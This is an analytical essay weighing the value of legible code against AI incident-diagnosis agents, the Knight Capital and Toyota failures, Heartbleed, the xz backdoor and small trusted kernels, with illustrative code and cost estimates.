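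Partial understanding of a system can be enough to restore it, as an outage at the social network Bluesky showed in April 2026. Hochstein recounts that a new internal service was sending requests that each listed 15,000 to 20,000 items, and every item opened its own network connection. The servers ran out of ports, the numbers that tell connections apart. The resulting errors flooded the logs, used up memory and crashed the service. At one point, Bluesky wrongly blamed an outside provider on its status page. The engineers restored the service before they had found the original cause, by spreading the connections across many local addresses, each with its own supply of ports. This fix required them to know how addresses and ports work together, but not to understand the whole system.

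### Diagnosis by AI agents

AI agents may further weaken the case for human understanding. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that agents are helping smaller teams find the causes of failures. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) argues that ordinary coding agents can already investigate many incidents if they have enough background information.

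*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, an agent had written a diagnosis with supporting evidence that narrowed the cause to either a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity. It left the engineer on duty to decide what to do. If diagnosis in the worked example took that long instead of 40 minutes, and clearer code still shortened it by a quarter, the saving would fall from 10 minutes to about 3.4. The billing module would then need nearly one outage a year to repay the work, instead of one every three years.

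Some agents also carry out repairs. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that their company's agent diagnosed and resolved every fault in SREGym-Lite, a benchmark that recreates real production failures in live systems. They also report that it handled half of all incidents at one customer, AngelList, without help. They are selling the product, and a benchmark can't include failures that nobody has seen yet. But they acknowledge that until the past year, agents were too quick to declare that they had found the answer.

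*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 754 faults in two cloud applications. The best results were 78% on one and 68% on the other. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, named the correct cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second. A responder who receives such an answer must either trust it or repeat part of the investigation. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), where models worked from written incident reports, a model attributed failed file uploads to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic among servers.

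Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own model. *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk by Palcuie, one of the company's reliability engineers, presents Claude as superb at reading logs but weak at telling causes from coincidences. According to a summary on daily.dev, Claude mistook a broken cache, a store of results meant to save repeated work, for a shortage of computing capacity. Someone who accepted that diagnosis could have added machines and left the fault in place. Claude also caught a case of fraud that people would have missed.

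In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), the incident specialist Beth Adele Long relays another speaker's point that bad predictions harm responders' performance much more than good ones improve it. Long recommends letting AI read a failing system but not change it. Kiro's agent mostly works within that limit, since 96.9% of its actions only read information.

These agents also depend on knowledge that people have already written down. Somarouthu credits his agent's background knowledge to years of investment in instructions, alarm notes and incident records. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a troubleshooting system built from the records of more than 1,300 incidents. They used these records because much of the necessary knowledge was scattered among documents and senior engineers, and written guides soon went out of date. Engineers can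 correct what the system has learned. Companies that use such agents may therefore get more value from legible incident records, even if their engineers read less code during an outage.

Opinions differ on whether engineers should keep practising diagnosis themselves. Google's *AI in SRE* calls it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially and recommends that engineers move on to higher-level work, although it also warns that an agent's mistakes can spread faster and further than a person's. Palcuie, according to daily.dev, fears that engineers who rely on AI will lose their skills and thinks companies should keep training them. Cook's point that operators learn a system's limits by dealing with failures supports Palcuie's view. If agents handle the routine outages, engineers will have had less practice when a hard one arrives and may also be less able to recognize a bad diagnosis.

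## Knight Capital and Toyota: failures blamed on code that was hard to understand

In principle, legible code could pay for itself by preventing one disaster. Critics have blamed two famous failures on code that people didn't understand. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through a software feature it had stopped using nine years earlier. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed the software in a Toyota for a fatal crash, although NASA had searched the same model's software for such a fault and found none.

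### What happened at Knight Capital

The fullest account is in the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which ended the agency's case against Knight. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to stock exchanges. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, also sent child orders, and a counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if anyone switched it on.

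In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. They also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, to switch on the new feature. This invented Python version shows the effect:

```python
# New code, on seven servers
if order.flag:
    send_to_retail_program(order)

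# Old code, on the eighth server
if order.flag:
    while order.shares_filled < order.shares_wanted:
        send_child_order(order)   # shares_filled no longer changes here
```

Knight installed the new code in stages starting on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. They mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

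Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent child orders without stopping. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but that account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. SMARS kept trading while they looked for the fault. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

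Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in 74 others. The SEC fined it $12 million for failing to control the risks of its access to the market, and described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule that requires such controls (SEC, 2013).

### Which precautions would have stopped it

| Link in the chain | Legible code | A deployment check | A trading limit |
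|---|---|---|---|
| Power Peg stays on the servers after 2003 | Yes, if that includes deleting unused code | No | No |
| Programmers move the counter in 2005 | Perhaps | No | No |
| Programmers reuse the flag | Yes | No | No |
| A technician misses the eighth server | No | Yes | No |
| Staff ignore 97 emails | Perhaps | No | No |
| SMARS sends millions of orders | No | No | Yes |
| Staff put the old code back into use on seven servers | Probably | Perhaps | Yes, by halting trading first |

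The simplest improvement to the code would have been a new flag with its own name. The eighth server would still have lacked the new feature, but nothing would have switched on Power Peg. With clearer code, the programmers in 2005 might also have seen that Power Peg relied on the counter. Retesting, which the SEC recommends, could have revealed the problem even if nobody had noticed this. The words "Power Peg disabled" in the emails would have alarmed only someone who knew that the update should have removed Power Peg altogether.

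Deleting unused code also carries risk. Power Peg did no harm in the nine years Knight left it unused, and the failure came from the update meant to replace it.

One of the other two precautions, comparing the files on the eight servers, was cheaper because it is a short job. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the whole event. The other, a trading limit, was more general because it works even if nobody has foreseen the fault. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit on its total position, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders.

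Such a limit greatly reduces what legible code is worth. Suppose clearer code cuts the yearly chance of a failure like Knight's by half a percentage point. That saves an expected $2.3 million a year without a working limit, but only $10,000 a year with one that would have kept the loss to $2 million.

Staff could also have stopped SMARS without understanding the fault. If losses built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. But Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

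Knight had some safeguards, but its staff didn't understand their gaps. One control capped the price of an order but didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. When the firm reviewed its controls in 2011, staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Their written description of the controls left out important trading systems for months, and reviewers spent considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls. A clear description of the safeguards might have helped Knight more than clearer code.

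### NASA's search of Toyota's code

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and a computer. Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be responsible.

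NASA's engineers identified two ways a Toyota could accelerate without the driver pressing the pedal and without the car recording an error. Two precise electrical faults could imitate a pressed pedal, or a software fault could open the throttle while the rest of the engine control kept working. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reports that the engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path to such a software fault. They judged the electronics an unlikely cause of the large accelerations that drivers described, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

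The complaints weren't clear evidence of an electronic fault either. They rose with publicity, but not consistently when Toyota introduced the new throttle. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the only known causes of dangerous incidents were two mechanical problems, sticking pedals and trapped pedals.

NASA's software appendix, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, reports that the code was hard to check because it contained 9,273 global variables, which any part of the program can read or change. A maintainer can check `amount_due` from the invoice program on its own, because nothing else alters the invoice total during the calculation. But they have to check every piece of code that uses a global variable. Suppose one task reads the value 10 and is about to add 1 when a more urgent task interrupts and changes the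 value to 20. The first task then resumes and writes 11, which erases the 20.

NASA estimated that checking all these variables by hand would take 17 to 34 weeks, at five to ten minutes each. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $77,000 to $155,000. Toyota told NASA that it had already done this, and NASA found no discrepancies in a small random sample. So people could check this code despite its structure, and a carmaker could easily afford it, though they would have to recheck parts of the code after each change.

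Names caused further trouble. One quantity appeared under 1,002 names, and the name `sts_flags1` referred to 57 different objects. The comments were in Japanese, so the Americans relied on translation software and an interpreter. Toyota's own engineers would have found the code easier to read because they knew, for instance, that a name beginning with `u4g_` meant a global variable holding a non-negative four-byte number.

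Toyota's code did better on other measures. The main source files had almost as many lines of comments as of code. One static-analysis tool issued 0.74 warnings per thousand lines, and NASA regards a figure near or below one as a sign of a well-managed process.

NASA also used model checking, in which a tool explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified version of a program. This proved that one of Toyota's methods for preventing interruptions worked correctly. Ideally, the engineers would have modelled the whole throttle system and tested a rule such as "the throttle is never wide open unless the driver has fully pressed the pedal". But the software was too large and complex for a study of about four months, and Toyota had no suitable simulation to start from, so they built six smaller models instead. Three passed, one was inconclusive, and two revealed potential problems, but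 these depended on unrealistic delays and NASA couldn't connect them to unintended acceleration.

NHTSA published its own report alongside NASA's. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm critical of Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

### The evidence in Bookout v. Toyota

In 2007 a 76-year-old driver, Jean Bookout, left an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) reports that Bookout was seriously injured and her passenger died. Bookout and the family of the passenger, Barbara Schwarz, sued Toyota. According to slides by Koopman (2014), a software-safety expert who testified for them, Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake. The plaintiffs took 150 feet of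 skid marks as a sign that she was braking against an open throttle.

Michael Barr, their other software expert, had examined the code with three colleagues over about 18 months. His slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe both its data and its flow of control as "spaghetti code". The data were tangled, with more than 11,000 global variables by one of NASA's counts. Barr measured the flow of control by cyclomatic complexity and found that 67 functions scored above 50, which he called "untestable". The function for the throttle angle scored above 100, which he called unmaintainable.

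### Cyclomatic complexity

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976. For a single function it is usually the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. This invented function has two decisions, so it scores 3:

```python
def throttle_angle(pedal, cruise_on, braking):
    angle = pedal
    if cruise_on:
        angle = max(angle, 20)
    if braking:
        angle = min(angle, 5)
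    return angle
```

Cruise control holds the throttle open by at least 20 degrees, and braking then limits it to 5. Suppose a programmer puts the two `if` statements in the wrong order. With the pedal at 10 degrees, the results are:

| Cruise control | Brake | Correct order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 10 | 10 |
| On | Off | 20 | 20 |
| Off | On | 5 | 5 |
| On | On | 5 | 20 |

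Both versions give the same results on the first three tests, even though those tests run every line and cover both outcomes of each decision. Only the fourth test shows that the faulty version keeps the throttle open while the driver brakes.

Each extra decision can double the number of combinations. Ten independent decisions allow 1,024, and 50 allow more than a quadrillion, which would take about 36 years to test at a million tests a second. Many combinations are impossible in practice, and testers can concentrate on the ones most likely to fail, but they have to understand the function to choose those well.

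Barr's cut-offs are rules of thumb, because code with a high score isn't always hard to test. A function that uses 60 `if` statements to look up the text for 60 error codes scores 61, but it is easy to read, and about 61 tests will cover it because only one case applies at a time.

Splitting a function into smaller ones can greatly reduce the number of combinations of decisions. If a team divides 50 decisions equally among ten functions, each function has 32 combinations, for a total of 320. But this works only if the functions don't affect one another, for example through global variables. NASA found that the nine files of Toyota's code for learning the pedal's resting position referred to 1,255 global variables defined elsewhere.

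### From tangled code to a crash

Barr's explanation of the crash depended on one of the 24 tasks on the car's main processor, known at the trial as Task X. It calculated the throttle angle, ran the cruise control and contained all five of the system's fail-safe modes. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that Barr called it "the kitchen-sink" task. If corrupted memory stopped Task X, the fail-safes would stop too, another task would keep the throttle motor running at the last angle, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect.

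When the plaintiffs' experts stopped Task X in test cars, unintended acceleration continued for 30 seconds. If the driver already had a foot on the brake, the one remaining safeguard acted only after they took it completely off. The tests didn't show that Task X had stopped in Bookout's car. Barr conceded that he couldn't identify the specific defect with certainty, though he thought Task X had more likely than not failed.

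Barr did find possible causes of corrupted memory. Programs keep track of unfinished functions in an area called the stack, and if it overflows, it can overwrite other data. Toyota had told NASA that the stack would never be more than 41% full, but Barr calculated that it could reach 94%, even before counting functions that call themselves. He argued that Toyota had missed some functions because the program called them through pointers, so the line making the call didn't name the function. If so, Toyota's analysts misjudged a safety margin partly because the code was hard to follow. Barr also said that the main processor's memory lacked the error correction NASA believed it had. Clearer code wouldn't necessarily have exposed that mistake, since it concerned the hardware.

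Koopman's testimony, in the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), was more about the system's design than its readability. The car had two chips, but both relied on the same component to convert sensor voltages into numbers, so one fault could give both chips wrong readings. Koopman called this a single point of failure and said a safe system needs two independent computers, each with its own inputs, that shut down if their results differ. Like a trading limit, such a design can contain the damage from faults in code that nobody understands. Even perfectly clear code can't protect a car from a single electrical fault that changes a number in memory.

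Koopman also questioned whether Toyota understood its suppliers' code. An internal 2007 document marked several steps for checking software as "no knowledge at Toyota". Denso, a parts maker, had done the detailed design. Koopman concluded that Toyota couldn't check Denso's code and had no independent certificate for it. Barr quoted a Toyota witness as saying the company didn't receive the source code for the chip that monitored the main processor.

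A columnist in *why every embedded software developer* (2017) called the plaintiffs' complaints about code quality "highly subjective", including those about global variables and violations of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for cars. The number of violations depends heavily on which rules people check. Barr cited more than 7,000 from NASA's partial check and found more than 80,000 with the full set of rules. About 99% of the violations in NASA's figures concern three rules on macros, which are shorthand that programmers define for themselves. A large total doesn't show that the throttle code was dangerous.

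### The verdict and a separate criminal case

In October 2013 the jury found for the plaintiffs. According to Barr's account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), the jury awarded $1.5 million for each victim and found that Toyota had shown reckless disregard, which could have led to punitive damages. Toyota then settled (*After losing verdict, Toyota settles in sudden acceleration case*, a 2013 thread on a Prius owners' forum), so no appeal court reviewed the software evidence. The jury only had to decide which explanation was more likely, so its verdict is weaker evidence of the cause than reproducing the fault would have been.

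In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation by the US Justice Department, and admitted that it had misled the public about floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick. The case didn't concern the throttle software, so the $1.2 billion isn't a cost of illegible code.

### The cost of not knowing

Investigators could trace each step from the unused code to Knight's loss, but neither NASA's study nor Barr's much longer one could prove whether Toyota's software was at fault. This uncertainty itself caused problems. Two teams of specialists spent months on the code, Toyota couldn't show a jury that its software was safe, and drivers couldn't know whether repairs to mats and pedals had removed the danger.

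Koopman told the jury that a company using its own internal safety standard must show that the standard is as good as the public ones. On this view, a carmaker is at fault if it can't show that its software is safe, even if nobody finds the fatal bug.

Clearer code would have made it easier for Toyota to show that its software was safe, if it was. If the software contained a fatal bug, clearer code could have helped the plaintiffs prove their case sooner, but it might also have helped Toyota's engineers find the bug before the crash. A company that expects lawsuits could therefore see some advantage in code that outsiders can't follow, even though its customers would be worse off.

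But legible code alone couldn't have settled what happened to Bookout. NASA noted that the cars had no way of recording the state of the software before an incident, and Barr complained that restarting the car erased the evidence. Knight's investigators could reconstruct the failure largely because they had records of the orders, the emails and the state of each server, regardless of how clear the code was. A carmaker that wants to explain crashes may therefore benefit more from a good event recorder than from clearer code.

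### What dramatic failures can't show

The table of Knight's precautions relies on hindsight. Each answer changes one event and assumes that everything else would have stayed the same. Allspaw, who studied how Etsy's engineers handled an outage, warned against this soon after the order came out, in a Kitchen Soap blog post titled *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He argued that the order can't and shouldn't serve as a postmortem. The SEC wrote it to establish that Knight had broken a rule, and it leaves out much that an engineer would want to know. For instance, it doesn't explain why the programmers reused the flag. They may have had a good reason, such as a fixed message format with no room for another setting. It also omits how many similar emails staff received on an ordinary day, so the 97 emails may stand out more now than they did then.

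Experiments suggest that people draw the wrong lessons when they imagine an accident turning out differently. In *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy*, Moore, Morris and Sim (1998) argue that this leads people to blame human error and try to correct the employees instead of the technology or the organization. In *The Counterfactual Fallacy*, West studied a related mistake, in which people feel that something ought not to have happened because it easily might not have. It is easy to imagine Knight's technician copying the files to one more server, so people blame the technician. But people will sometimes miss a step, and if Knight had only replaced the technician, it would still have had no second check and no working limit.

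Allspaw (2019) contrasts Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading in 2015. He uses both to discuss "sacrifice decisions", in which people give up one goal to protect another. To disconnect SMARS at once, which is the obvious choice in hindsight, Knight's staff would have had to turn away customers before they knew how serious the problem was.

Dramatic failures are also a poor guide to how often confusing code causes harm. Suppose ten of 1,000 trading systems fail badly, and investigators find confusing code in eight of the ten. If 800 of all the systems have confusing code, then 1% of the confusing systems failed and so did 1% of the clear ones, so confusing code made no difference. If only 400 have it, 2% of the confusing systems failed, compared with about 0.3% of the clear ones. The ten postmortems would be the same in both cases, and nobody has counted the confusing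 systems that never failed. A company can therefore use Knight's failure to estimate how much a disaster might cost, but not how much less likely clearer code would make one.

Investigators also look much harder at systems that have failed. Barr's team spent 18 months on Toyota's code, and comparable code from other carmakers might have looked just as bad after the same scrutiny. NASA compared the Camry's code with a piece of flight software. The Camry's code had 31 variable names with more than one meaning and the flight software had 55, but the flight software had more than three times as many names in total. A fair test would score the legibility of a random sample of similar systems before anyone knew which would fail, then compare how often the clear and confusing ones failed.

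## Security: flaws in hard-to-read code and the case for small trusted cores

Knight Capital's servers sent their unwanted orders by accident, but people search for security flaws on purpose. If a program fails only when a message's stated length is impossible, ordinary users may not run into the fault in 20 years. An attacker who finds it once can use it against every computer that runs the program.

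Such flaws are more likely to go unnoticed in hard-to-read code. A reviewer who can't trace where a value came from can't tell whether anybody has checked it. Testing may not catch the flaw either, because testers mostly try the inputs that users are supposed to send. And a planted flaw looks much like the rest of a project that is already full of odd scripts and unexplained exceptions.

### Heartbleed's missing check

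OpenSSL is a free library that websites, mail servers and many other programs use to encrypt their connections. In March 2012 its developers released a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends some text and states its length, and the second sends the same text back. According to Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the length of the message it had received. This invented Python version treats the server's memory as one long piece of text:

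```python
# "hello" has just arrived. The rest was already in memory.
memory = "hello" + "password=tulip7"

def heartbeat_reply(payload):
    return memory[:payload]
```

If the sender states a length of 5, the server replies `hello`, but if the sender states 20, it replies `hellopassword=tulip7`. OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407* (2014) warned that a stranger could read up to 64 kilobytes of the real program's memory at a time this way. That memory might contain passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity.

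The Heartbleed fix took only a few lines. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* gives the missing check, which is that the stated payload length, plus one byte for the message type, two for the length field and 16 for padding, must not exceed the number of bytes received. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on March 21, 2014, two years after the flawed code was released.

### Why tools and tests missed it

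Many tools look specifically for programs that read past the end of their data, and people regularly ran such tools on OpenSSL. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, concludes that the best-known commercial static-analysis tools would have missed Heartbleed in normal use, and blames the complexity of OpenSSL's code. A tool had to follow the sender's number through several layers of indirection to connect it with the copying of memory. One company's tool found the flaw only after somebody pointed it at the right part of the program, because a full search was too slow. One person reported that a free tool, CQual++, did find the flaw, but described the tool as hard to run and interpret.

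Most test suites check that correct messages get correct replies, so they never send the kind of message an attacker would. Tools that list untested lines couldn't have helped either, because the flaw was a missing line.

The Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently on April 2 by fuzzing, or sending a program huge numbers of malformed messages and watching for odd behaviour. A fuzzer can find a flaw in code that nobody understands, so fuzzing can partly replace legibility. But OpenSSL's code hindered such tools. *LibreSSL at BSDCan*, notes on a talk by the OpenBSD developer Bob Beck, explains that OpenSSL managed its own memory and by default never returned any to the operating system, so tools that check for memory misuse couldn't detect mistakes.

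### Whether clearer code would have exposed it

*attack of the week openssl heartbleed* (2014) describes the flaw as "surprisingly small". A reader could see it by asking whether the sender could give a false payload length, without understanding the whole library.

A better name might have prompted that question. NIST's formula shows that the programmers called the stated length `payload`, which sounds like the text itself. The name `claimed_length` might have made a reviewer wonder who was claiming it. In Schankin and colleagues' experiment, better names helped experienced programmers find semantic errors.

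Clear names can't make up for a missing check, though. A safer design would give programmers a single routine that reads text from a message and rejects any attempt to read past the end. Programmers then wouldn't have to remember the check in each new feature, and reviewers would have one routine to study instead of hundreds of places where somebody might have forgotten it.

Mehta found the flaw while reviewing the source code, so a skilled reader could see it in the code as it stood. The main thing OpenSSL lacked was such readers. Beck said people had avoided the code because it was "too horrible to look at". If so, clearer code would have helped more by making people willing to read the file than by making this mistake obvious.

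### Too little money and too few people who understood the code

In an essay reproduced in *economics of free software* (2014), Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wrote that its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time for more than half a million lines of code. That calculation excludes the foundation's income from support contracts and consulting, but its total revenue never passed $1 million in a year. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time of Heartbleed according to Wheeler, but none according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020).

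More money alone might not have helped quickly. In another part of the essay, carried by Zeus News, Marquess says the foundation had about $100,000 of signed contracts that it couldn't start because no qualified OpenSSL developer was free. At its rate of $250 an hour, that was only 400 hours of work. Walden reports that the code discouraged newcomers because it was so hard to understand. Illegible code can therefore cause a shortage of maintainers, which leaves the existing ones no time to make it clearer.

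Donors sent OpenSSL about $9,000 in the first week or so after Heartbleed, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Marquess thought the project needed half a dozen full-time staff. The Linux Foundation set up a fund that paid for two developers, and donations paid for two more. OpenSSL (2023) describes the project as still depending partly on selling support to companies.

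### What OpenSSL and LibreSSL cleaned up

From February 2015 OpenSSL's developers reformatted the entire library, deleted obsolete files and split long functions. Walden found that the number of program statements fell by 10.8% and average cyclomatic complexity by 7.3%. People also found many more flaws:

| Period | Flaws reported per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 4 | 5.6 |
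| 2014–2016 | 30 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 7 | 4.2 |

Of the 91 flaws found in OpenSSL from 2014 to 2016, 86 were in code written before Heartbleed. So OpenSSL had few known flaws before 2014 mostly because few people were looking for them.

Not all of this can be credited to clearer code. Over the same period the project gained four paid developers, compulsory review, more tests and regular fuzzing. Only 16 flaw reports give the method of discovery, which was fuzzing in every case. There was also less new code, and people had less time to find flaws in it. The number of contributors rose from 51 in the 16 years before Heartbleed to 554 in the next five and a half years. Fame and a move to the code-sharing site GitHub probably account for much of that increase, and 60% of the newcomers contributed only once.

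Beck and other developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, preferred to start a fork, a separate version developed from a copy of OpenSSL, which they called LibreSSL. They counted 388,000 lines of C in the release they copied, and within 30 days they had deleted about 90,000 of them, or 23%. They removed older encryption methods and support for obsolete computers. Beck said they finally decided to fork because of OpenSSL's memory manager, not Heartbleed.

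Deleting a feature removes its flaws as well as the need to read its code. For example, OpenSSL's support for an old, insecure protocol later exposed its users to an attack called DROWN. But anyone who still relied on a deleted feature had to find another library or maintain the old one.

### What Heartbleed cost everyone else

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted websites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the top 100. Installing the fix was quick, but owners also had to assume that somebody had stolen their private keys, and replace both the keys and the certificates used to verify a site's identity.

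Among sites that were still vulnerable to Heartbleed after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that more than 87% of the vulnerable certificates had still not been revoked after three weeks. Wheeler describes how attackers used Heartbleed to break into an American hospital company, exposing the data of an estimated 4.5 million patients.

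The website figures allow a rough estimate of part of the cost. About 45% of the top million sites used encryption, so between 108,000 and 248,000 were vulnerable. If each owner spent two hours on repairs at $100 an hour, the total was $22 million to $50 million. That would have paid four full-time developers, at the same rate and a combined $800,000 a year, for 27 to 62 years. Those developers might still have missed the flaw, and the people who maintained OpenSSL bore hardly any of the cost. But the estimate leaves out mail servers, home devices, password changes and stolen data.

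### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker came close to planting a backdoor, a secret way in, on a large share of the world's Linux servers. The attacker put it in xz Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu software packages used xz Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless improvement, followed by others. In spring 2022 other accounts, probably fake, began to complain about slow progress and demand a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

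Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified everything Jia Tan contributed and found only eight malicious commits. Most of the contributions were documentation and translation, which need little expertise and attract little scrutiny.

The attacker, Jia Tan, hid the backdoor in files that nobody expected to be able to read. Developers test compression programs on damaged and unusual files, and according to xz's own notes, many of its test files had no readable source. Jia Tan added the hidden program as two more of these. The instructions for extracting it were in the build scripts, which turn source code into a finished program. The crucial script was only in the packages that Jia Tan published for each release, not in the shared repository where other contributors worked. Release packages normally contain extra scripts, so the difference didn't look suspicious.

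Another of the changes broke xz's test for a security feature called Landlock. The build scripts checked whether a computer supported Landlock by trying to compile a tiny program that used it. Jia Tan put a small typo in that program, so it failed to compile on every computer and the test always reported Landlock as missing. Collin may have approved the change without noticing the typo. Even a reader who spotted it would have had no reason to suspect anything worse than carelessness.

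### How an engineer found the backdoor

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. In his report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a failed login takes 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. He also remembered unexplained errors from a memory-checking tool. He recorded what the login program did with and without the suspect library, found where the two runs diverged, and traced the difference to xz. He announced the backdoor on March 29, about five weeks after the first infected release. By then, the main Linux distributions had included it mostly in test versions, and nobody is known to have used it.

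Freund found the backdoor because he knew how long a login should take and investigated a half-second delay. He wasn't a security researcher and wasn't reviewing xz.

Legible build scripts might have stopped the attack, but tidier program code would not have, because the attacker avoided the program code. Pappas and Gazzillo (2026), in *Build Code is Still Code*, argue that developers check build code much less carefully than program code, although Linux alone has more than 200,000 lines of build code. They wrote a 177-line checker that records which files each stage of a build opens. When they added a rule that the compiling stage should not open test files, the checker flagged exactly the two files that contained the backdoor. However, they already knew where the backdoor was hidden when they wrote the rule. They also found that extending the rule to the earlier configuring stage would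 raise dozens of false alarms, because xz's scripts legitimately open test files then. A project therefore has to keep its build simple before it can apply such a rule strictly.

Collin had to review almost three years of Jia Tan's work to check that nothing else was malicious. He also removed some harmless changes because they made the code harder to maintain.

### Keeping the trusted part small

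The attacker's target, the login program OpenSSH, doesn't use xz. Several Linux distributions had modified it to notify systemd, the program that starts and stops other programs, once it was ready. The library they used for this also loaded xz's compression library. This made a file compressor part of remote login's trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must be correct for it to be secure. On March 5, 2024, systemd's developers accepted a change that stopped loading xz's library this way, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. Cox's timeline suggests that the change would have defeated the attack, and the attacker may have been hurrying to get ahead of it.

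In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to keep protection mechanisms as simple and small as possible, a general principle they called economy of mechanism. They argued that ordinary use doesn't reveal unwanted ways into a system, so people have to inspect the code line by line, and they can do that only if it is small. Gernot Heiser's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018) traces official support for the idea to the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1983.

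The kernel, the core of the operating system, has unrestricted control of the machine and is the largest part of most trusted computing bases. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, put Linux's kernel at 26 million lines. It includes file systems, network code and device drivers, so a mistake in the driver for one obscure device can give an attacker control of the entire computer. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions and runs everything else as separate programs with limited powers. The microkernel seL4, which Heiser helped to develop, has about 9,000 lines.

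If one person read 200 lines an hour, they could read seL4 in 45 hours. Linux would take them 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, and its developers would have rewritten much of it by then. At an optimistic rate of one bug in every 2,000 lines, Linux would contain 13,000 bugs and seL4 four or five.

### How many Linux flaws a small kernel would prevent

Biggs and colleagues took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical as of late 2017. They asked what effect each would have in a hypothetical system with all of Linux's features, built on a microkernel. Two of them judged every flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They had enough information to classify 112.

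| Effect on a well-designed application | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, with any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel has a proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only disable a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as before | 5 | 4% |

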